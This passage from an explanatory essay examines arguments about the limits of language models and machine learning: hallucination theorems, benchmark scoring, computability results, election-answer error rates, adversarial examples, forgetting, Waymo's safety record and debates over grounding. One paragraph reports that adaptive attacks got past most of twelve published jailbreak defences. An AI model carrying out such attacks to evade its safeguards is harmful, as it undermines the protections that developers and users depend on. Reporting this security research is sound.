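A model that gives the right date for every birthday in its training text and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a false date. But it predicts text poorly, because obituaries and encyclopedias rarely say that the writer doesn't know when someone was born. If the training text always gives a date, this model's δ is 20%, which cancels the 20% in the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". They point out that anyone could use a database of questions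 and answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it declines to answer anything else.

The theorem therefore doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained well beyond the base model. It explains where hallucinations come from, but not why they remain after post-training.

### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6, while admitting uncertainty scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. If the benchmark instead deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the 60% guess would have an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

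If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though possibly less than for an answer with a few false details.

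The arithmetic is indisputable, but it only shows what a model would do if it maximized its score on these tests. Measuring how much of any product's hallucination comes from the pressure to score well would require an experiment that changed only the scoring.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried something close to this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, without search or extended reasoning. They first used reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors and found no consistent gain, but each training run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the method. Then, without changing the model, they trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if the estimate was above the required confidence of 65% or 85%.

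On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong, while a filter based on the original model's own confidence answered 20.2% and got 23.0% wrong. Per thousand questions, the selector gave about 107 more answers with almost the same number of errors (45 rather than 46). On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still scored worse than a system that never answers. What it had learned about the model's reliability did not carry over well enough to new questions.

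Part of the problem may be that models fail to use information they already have. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones lacked a document needed for the answer. They compared the models' scores for first words that begin an answer with those for first words that begin a refusal. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). Yet answering usually scored lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the models did distinguish between them to some extent.

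Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the network. Those that promote answering act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier that used the activity of these components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. Errors that a classifier can catch in this way are avoidable, at least in models of this size.

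### A truth that contradicts every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made a much broader claim using diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In a simplified version of the argument, there is an endless numbered list of models and another of yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to each question is defined as the opposite of the answer that the model with the same number gives, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

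| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 answers | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 answers | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 answers | no | yes | **no** |
| The truth is | no | no | yes |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. If the rule is applied to each model infinitely many times instead of once, every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training does not prevent this, because the list can include every state a model passes through during training.

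This proof works for any collection of models that a program can list one by one. Mohsin and colleagues apply it to all computable language models, reasoning that a program can list them because they are countable. A program can list all transformers with finite-precision weights, but no program can list all models if "model" means any program that always gives an answer. If one could, the truth in the bottom row would be computable, so the program that computes it would be on the list and would have to give an answer different from its own.

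Xu and colleagues avoid this by proving their most general theorem for one model at a time. For every computable model, there is a computable truth that it gets wrong infinitely often, and this truth may differ from model to model. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a version in which all models fail on the same truth. That truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would never be wrong.

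One question with this structure is "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", both are false. A person limited to those answers cannot answer it truthfully either. Because the theorems apply to every program, they cannot show that language models are worse than other kinds of software.

Some surveys draw a stronger conclusion from these proofs. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), they imply that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. That is true only if "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever a definite answer exists. In the ordinary sense of the word, a model that always declined to answer would never hallucinate.

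### The price of "I don't know"

A model that always declines to answer is useless, so the important question is how much a program can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies a classical result about sets of numbers to this question.

The axioms of ordinary arithmetic prove some statements written in its language, refute others, and, by Gödel's theorem, leave some undecided. Logicians have long known that the provable and the refutable statements are computably inseparable, meaning that no program that always finishes can divide all statements into two groups, with every provable statement in one and every refutable statement in the other. This is true even if the program can put the undecided statements in either group.

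Suppose a program always replied "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and said "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. Separating its "yes" answers from its other replies would then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which no program can do. So any program that always replies and is never wrong must say "I don't know" to some statements that the axioms settle. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could store any finite number of missing answers in a table.

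A program can search through all possible proofs in order, and it will eventually find a proof or refutation of a statement if one exists. If neither exists, the search never ends. Imamura notes that a system allowed to run forever could correctly answer every statement that has a proof or refutation. A system that has to reply needs a rule for when to stop searching, and any computable rule will sometimes stop too early.

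This makes the limit a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering many questions. The trade-off does not arise in every subject. A program can determine whether any statement is true or false in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and in the basic algebra of real numbers. Imamura describes the result as a worst-case theorem, not an estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

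The other theorems of this type give no rate either. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* gives the reply in its title, since a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks. Suppose that only one question in a million is longer than 5,000 words. A model that is wrong only about longer questions gives at most one false answer in a million, even though there are infinitely many questions it gets wrong. Such a program must exist, because the number of shorter questions is finite and a table could hold all their answers. This shows that computability does not force frequent errors. However, the table would be far too large to build, so it remains open how rare training can make errors.

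### Valid text and varied text

Related theorems concern whether a generator can learn to produce only valid text and still produce all of it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a model of learning in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, in any order, and after each one the generator must produce a new string. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are valid.

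Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can always succeed, whatever the list, even though identifying which language the opponent picked is often impossible. Their method keeps moving to smaller sets of strings that are likely to be safe, so it may end up producing only a small part of the language.

A simple case shows why breadth is harder. Suppose the language is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. A generator that names one number at a time can choose the smallest that nobody has mentioned yet and make at most one error. But a language model can produce many outputs at any moment, so a stricter test is whether its whole range of possible outputs is eventually right. When the generator's range includes every number, the opponent picks one that has not appeared, say 17, and withholds it. If the generator keeps 17 in its range forever, it is wrong in the case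 where 17 is the exception. If it drops 17, the opponent reveals 17 and starts again with another number, so the generator never settles on the full range.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a generator must either keep some invalid strings or lose some valid ones whenever examples alone are not enough for a learner to tell the languages in a list apart. Losing valid strings is called mode collapse when the remaining range is narrow. The theorem covers generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including those that build their output step by step. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the conclusion to all the formal definitions of breadth in earlier work.

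The conflict is milder if the generator doesn't have to cover the whole language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that a generator can produce only valid output from some point on and still cover a positive fraction of the language. Researchers are still studying how large that fraction can be, including in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

These theorems also assume that the generator receives only valid examples. In the whole-number case, a single correction would be enough, because the generator could include every number until someone marked 17 as wrong, and then drop it. Post-training supplies such corrections, but only for outputs that people or automatic checks examine. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* leaves open what extra information would be enough in general.

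### Error rates in 2026

The error rates measured in current chatbots depend heavily on what the testers ask and what they count as an error. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026).

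In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more favourable result. NPR's reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to ask chatbots about false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots mostly rejected the stories and exposed users to fewer falsehoods than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the search results.

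The largest test of the autumn concerned the American midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to run it, and Gardner (2026) presents the results for the nonprofit in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered the candidates in 63 close races and the rules for voting. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters really ask.

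In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all topics, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. That is about a seventh of the figure in the Forum AI study, but the two tests used different questions, services and standards, so the gap is weak evidence that chatbots improved between May and October.

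One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each service supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. Theorems that apply to every program cannot explain differences this large. Voting rules also differ from the birthdays of strangers, because election offices publish them and a chatbot with a search tool can look them up. Most of these errors must therefore come from which sources a service finds, how current they are, and how it uses them.

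Error rates alone can also mislead, because a service can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. In the same test, 14% of English voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer. The figure was 32% for the same questions in Spanish, which the researchers asked in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

On 20 October, six days before Gardner published these results, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT's answers about voting now draw on registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works. The organization compiles this information with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes.

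## Limits claimed for machine learning in general

The results described so far concern transformers, text generators, or programs that must always reply. Other arguments concern learning from examples in general, whether the examples are sentences, photographs or recordings of people driving. Some are theorems about every possible learner, and others come from experiments that tested trained networks under conditions absent from their training data.

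### No free lunch

Suppose a program has learned from the numbers 1 to 98, with even numbers labeled "yes" and odd numbers labeled "no". It must now label 99 and 100. There are four possible pairs of labels, and the table shows how two learners score on each.

| True labels of 99 and 100 | Learner that continues the pattern (no, yes) | Learner that reverses it (yes, no) |
|---|---|---|
| no, yes | 100% | 0% |
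| no, no | 50% | 50% |
| yes, yes | 50% | 50% |
| yes, no | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other learner also averages 50%, because any answer for 99 is right in exactly two of the four rows, as is any answer for 100.

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that no learning method predicts better than any other on inputs outside the training data, when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Such results became known as no-free-lunch theorems. One of his examples is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods by holding back part of the data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, this does no better on inputs outside the training data than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that predicts the held-back data worst.

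The theorem gives all four rows of the table equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption already implies that the training data carry no evidence about the remaining labels. Under this assumption, ninety-eight numbers that fit a pattern give no reason to expect that the ninety-ninth will fit it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used Kolmogorov complexity to show how rare patterns are among all possible data. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A one-line program can print a thousand alternating labels, while a thousand coin flips usually need a program about as long as the list itself. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all possible lists of yes-or-no labels of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter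 than the list. For a saving of 100 bits, that is fewer than two lists in 10³⁰. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average are therefore noise, from which no method could learn anything.

Real data have more structure than random data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections far below the length that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that held for new rows. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even GPT networks with random, untrained weights gave simple sequences higher probability.

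None of this proves that the world will stay regular, a problem philosophers have discussed since David Hume in the eighteenth century. But a person who labels 99 and 100 also averages 50% over the four rows, so the theorem gives no reason to expect less of machines than of people. A related, more informative theorem shows that every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly, so no method is best at everything. Whether such tasks come up in practice depends on the world.

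### A claimed proof about human-like behaviour

A learner also needs enough time to find the pattern. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem that Blum and Rivest published in 1992 about a network with two hidden units and one output, each of which can only be on or off. Deciding whether any weights let this network fit a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete, so no fast method exists for all cases unless one exists for thousands of other hard problems. The theorem is about the worst case, and engineers routinely train networks a billion times larger on the cases they meet in practice.

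A far more ambitious theorem comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning, now or with any future method. Their premises are deliberately generous to the engineer, whom they call Dr. Ingenia:

1. Human thinking is a form of computation, so some algorithm does produce human behaviour.
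2. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows. Each pairs a situation, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors.
3. Ingenia may use any learning method to look for a program of limited size.
4. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, and the method only has to find it some of the time.
5. The method counts as feasible if the work it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

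If people might do any of |B_s| things in situation s, out of |B| possible things, the program A passes when

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. With four possible actions, one of them human-like, chance is 25%. If ε(n) is 1/n, a program for situations of 100 bits passes with 26%.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made of a string of n bits and one further bit. Either some small, fast program predicts the further bit every time, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could give it pairs from the source, test the resulting program on fresh pairs, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat a coin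 toss, the source must be predictable. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to whole human abilities such as language and perception.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the premises and the proof. The examples come from human behaviour in the premises, but in the proof they come from the puzzle's source, which can be almost anything that a computer can sample quickly. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle without any contradiction. If Ingenia's method must instead work on every such source, the proof works, but it shows only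 that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaced "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, though neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

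One way to repair the proof might be to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can scramble a message with pen and paper using a secret random key, but without the key, neither a learner nor a human observer could predict the result. For ordinary algorithms, the training data might include the intermediate steps or a program that does the same thing, and either would make learning much easier. Guerzhoy also points out that a learning method is built to favour some solutions over others, and this bias may suit human data even if a blind search would take impossibly long.

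This reply refutes the proof, but it does not show that learning human behaviour is feasible, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. It has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

The theorem's low standard also makes its conclusion hard to reconcile with what language models already do. Choosing the next word in a book is human behaviour, and the text before it is the situation. GPT-1 read up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 40,000, or nearly 8,000 bits, and its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 18 tokens. A token drawn from those predictions matches the author's at least once in 18 tries on average, compared with once in 40,000 for a random token. Success at one input length cannot refute a statement about how difficulty grows with length, but van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fall short of the theorem's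 low standard.

The later paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures that use language were intractable for any physical process, their appearance on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is weaker than the first reply, because evolution did not work from a list of examples of human behaviour and produced brains of one particular size, while intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The paper also sorts well-known arguments against language models by type and finds that a surprising number are about learnability, even when they seem to be about expressivity.

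### When the training data stop being a guide

The learner in the number example succeeds if 99 and 100 follow the same pattern as the numbers before them. Experiments have repeatedly shown that neural networks can fail when a pattern in their training data does not hold elsewhere.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. In one, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and in the other about 1%. A network could therefore do well by recognizing which system an X-ray came from, and the researchers found that networks could do this almost perfectly. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the pneumonia detector ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure fell to 82%. Researchers call relying on such cues shortcut learning. More X-rays from the same two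 systems would not have fixed the problem, because the shortcut would have worked on those too.

People can also make a network fail deliberately by giving it an adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the network then classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

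Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network computes a score from 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering each value by 0.007 at random shifts the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, every change raises the score, by 10.5 in total. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on altered images of handwritten digits, which cut its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

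Defences have improved since then, but determined attackers still get through. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A decade of work had not removed this weakness, though no proof shows that every learned system must have it, and people have visual illusions too.

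Data can also change without anyone intending harm, which researchers call distribution shift. When OpenAI introduced its image model CLIP in 2021, it compared CLIP with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard network fell to 25.2% and CLIP to 60.2%. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the standard network scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, and its smaller drops show that the standard network's large ones are not a property of neural networks in general. But the web contains many sketches, so the test sketches may have been less unfamiliar to CLIP. Wider training data make unfamiliar inputs rarer but don't show how well a network handles them when they occur. Researchers make a similar point about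 language models when they reword familiar problems.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Continuing to train a network when conditions change can erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and settles on weights of 1 and 1. It then learns that (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The old input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, and training would find them if it used both examples together, but the second round used only the new one. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new.

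Language models forget in the same way. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by updating all its weights, and its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only those it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned as much, but its score on the old questions fell by only 11%. Most of the forgetting therefore depended on which weights were updated.

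A network may also become worse at learning anything new. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 new ones of the same two kinds, but not on earlier pairs. It classified 89% of the test images correctly on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers, although the tasks had not become harder.

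One cause is units that stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the weights drift until that sum is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the network's answer, so training has no signal for repairing it. A new network has few such units, but many can accumulate as training continues.

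In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues found the same decline in programs that cycled through a series of Atari games. They largely prevented it by using units with two outputs, one for the positive part of the sum and one for the negative part, so that one output is always active.

Dohare and colleagues developed another remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights. With it, their networks kept learning indefinitely. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), the *Nature* version of their work, concludes that the problem "is not inherent in artificial neural networks". It also argues that gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used in nearly all training, is not enough without a source of randomness. The limit therefore comes from the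 usual training method. The networks tested were small by current standards, and companies do not train a language model on thousands of unrelated tasks in sequence, so the experiments do not show how much plasticity a GPT model loses.

Developers can also store what a system learns outside its weights, as Codex does when it saves notes from one context window to the next. Adding a note overwrites nothing the system has already learned, and a user can read, correct or delete it. For example, if a model notes that a program's tests fail unless a certain server is running, it can avoid running them without the server the next day. But the model has to find the note when it needs it, and notes are a poor substitute for practice, just as a page of chess advice doesn't give a beginner the skill that a year of games would. Work like Lin and colleagues' matters because changing the weights may be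 the only way to store skills that take practice.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars test machine learning outside the laboratory, because they can always encounter something on the road that no engineer anticipated. The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. Its cars combine learned networks with detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, so their record reflects the whole system and not only the networks.

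By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

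The company produced these figures itself, but outside evidence supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Since no two journeys are identical, a crash rate averaged over so many miles is strong evidence that learned systems can drive in scenes they have not already seen.

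Waymo's data is weaker evidence about unusual conditions. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An earlier release compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, excluding freeways.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. One had also tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses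 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

In a construction zone, cones and temporary signs override the painted lanes and the map, which are reliable nearly everywhere else. Errors there resemble the failures under distribution shift, although it is not clear from the public reports what went wrong inside the software. Such a weakness may not appear in crash statistics, because a car can enter a closed lane without hitting anything.

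Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in others, and a correction can reach the whole fleet at once. When a person misreads a work zone, by contrast, the next driver may well get it right. The November pause was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California.

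## Whether text alone can teach a model about the world

GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned only from text, unlike Waymo's networks, which learn from cameras and other sensors. Many researchers have argued that text alone cannot teach a program what words refer to or how physical objects behave. One argument is based on the nature of meaning, and another on a comparison of the amount of data in text with the amount that reaches a child's eyes.

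### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

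The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies with a phrase B often used: "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with that. But then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because a useful reply requires matching words to real objects.

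They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends by it, which concerns something outside language. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. To learn meaning, a system must learn how forms relate to things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Data that show only one side of a relation do not contain enough information to learn it, however much data there is.

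Bender and Koller defend the claim about one-sided data with two more thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of their output, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of uncaptioned photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous because the training data lack the information the tests require.

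In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave this view its best-known slogan. Their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by how likely they are to combine, without reference to their meaning.

Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction with the octopus story. They predicted that such a system would eventually give itself away, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. When they tried the bear question on GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, including ones that nobody has asked before. A program doesn't have to memorize replies, because it can apply general rules to new inputs, as a calculator does with numbers nobody has typed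 into it.

### Meaning as a pattern of relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. People understand many words without being able to point to what they refer to. For example, knowing what a mortgage is mostly means knowing how it relates to loans, houses, interest and repossession. A language model can learn such relations from text, and Piantadosi and Hill argued that researchers should look for them in how its internal states relate to each other. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether meaning consists of such relations, so the reply doesn't refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, but it shows that their conclusion depends on that definition.

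Relations between words can also help identify what they refer to. Suppose the octopus learns from the telegrams that Arden is 30 kilometres from Brook, Brook is 40 from Cole, and Cole is 50 from Arden. It then finds a map with three unlabelled dots whose distances are in the ratio 3:4:5. Only one way of matching the names to the dots fits these distances, although no message mentioned the map. If all three towns were 40 kilometres apart, the octopus could not tell which was which. A learner can therefore match words to things without seeing them paired, as long as the pattern of relations is irregular and the learner can observe the things separately.

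Balestriero and LeCun (2026) came close to the photograph experiment in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They compared language models with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions. For each of 1,024 images with accompanying text, they listed the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and the ten most similar texts according to the language model. About 1% of the items would match by chance. For Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese language model with 72 billion weights, 15.4% matched.

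A further test matched text to images without any image–text pairs, using only the geometry of the two sets, as in the map example. The system then had to name what was in a picture, choosing from 100 categories. With language models of up to 8 billion weights, its first five guesses included the right category at most 56% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Balestriero and LeCun raised this to 64% with their own text network, but they trained it on pairs of captions for the same scene, information that ordinary text lacks. Even 56% is strong evidence against the claim that the test is impossible, though naming a category is easier than counting jumping dogs.

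Real text also contains more evidence of meaning than the thought experiments assume. Code, for example, includes tests, such as a line stating that add(2, 3) should equal 5. Bender and Koller accept that such tests give a learner partial access to what programs do, but say the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognize them. A model that predicts the next token doesn't need this, because working out the sum is one way to predict the 5.

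### A child's eyes and the internet's text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that training on text will never produce human-level AI because text contains too little information. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 November, he said in a recent interview that language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes per token, this comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. He compares this with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, which gives about 115 terabytes through vision alone.

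Yann LeCun has made this argument for years with different numbers. He gave an earlier version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 TB |
| Rate of the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Visual data by age four | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
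| Visual data compared with text | about 58 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

Most of the change comes from the assumed rate of a single nerve fibre. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives ten bytes per second for each fibre in its summary of the earlier version, while Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports a conversation in which LeCun used one byte per second. The lower figure fits the biology better. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 megabytes per second for two eyes. The child's advantage has shrunk from a factor of 58 to less than 2, but LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same, so it can't rest on the ratio.

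The number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner can get from them. "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." takes 49 bytes, which the optic nerves carry in about 25 millionths of a second, but learning the same fact by observation would take far longer. On the other hand, a thousand words about tying shoelaces may teach a child less than watching someone do it once. According to Le's summary, LeCun answers the objection that video is repetitive by saying that self-supervised learning (learning to predict some parts of the data from others) needs repetition. But a year of video of a blank wall is extremely repetitive and teaches almost nothing. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in the calculation, yet they reach human-level intelligence through touch, hearing, movement and conversation.

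Children get far less language data than models do, however. Frank (2023) estimated that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, over 8,000 times as many. Something must make up for the difference, whether it is children's senses, the people who talk to them or a better way of learning, but the comparison cannot show which.

LeCun's own research suggests that learning from text is inefficient, which is a weaker claim than that text can never be enough. On one collection of captions, next-token prediction needed 900 million training samples to match DINOv2 about as closely as Balestriero and LeCun's method did with 21.6 million. But their language models did move closer to DINOv2 as they grew.

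### Board positions, street maps and orbits

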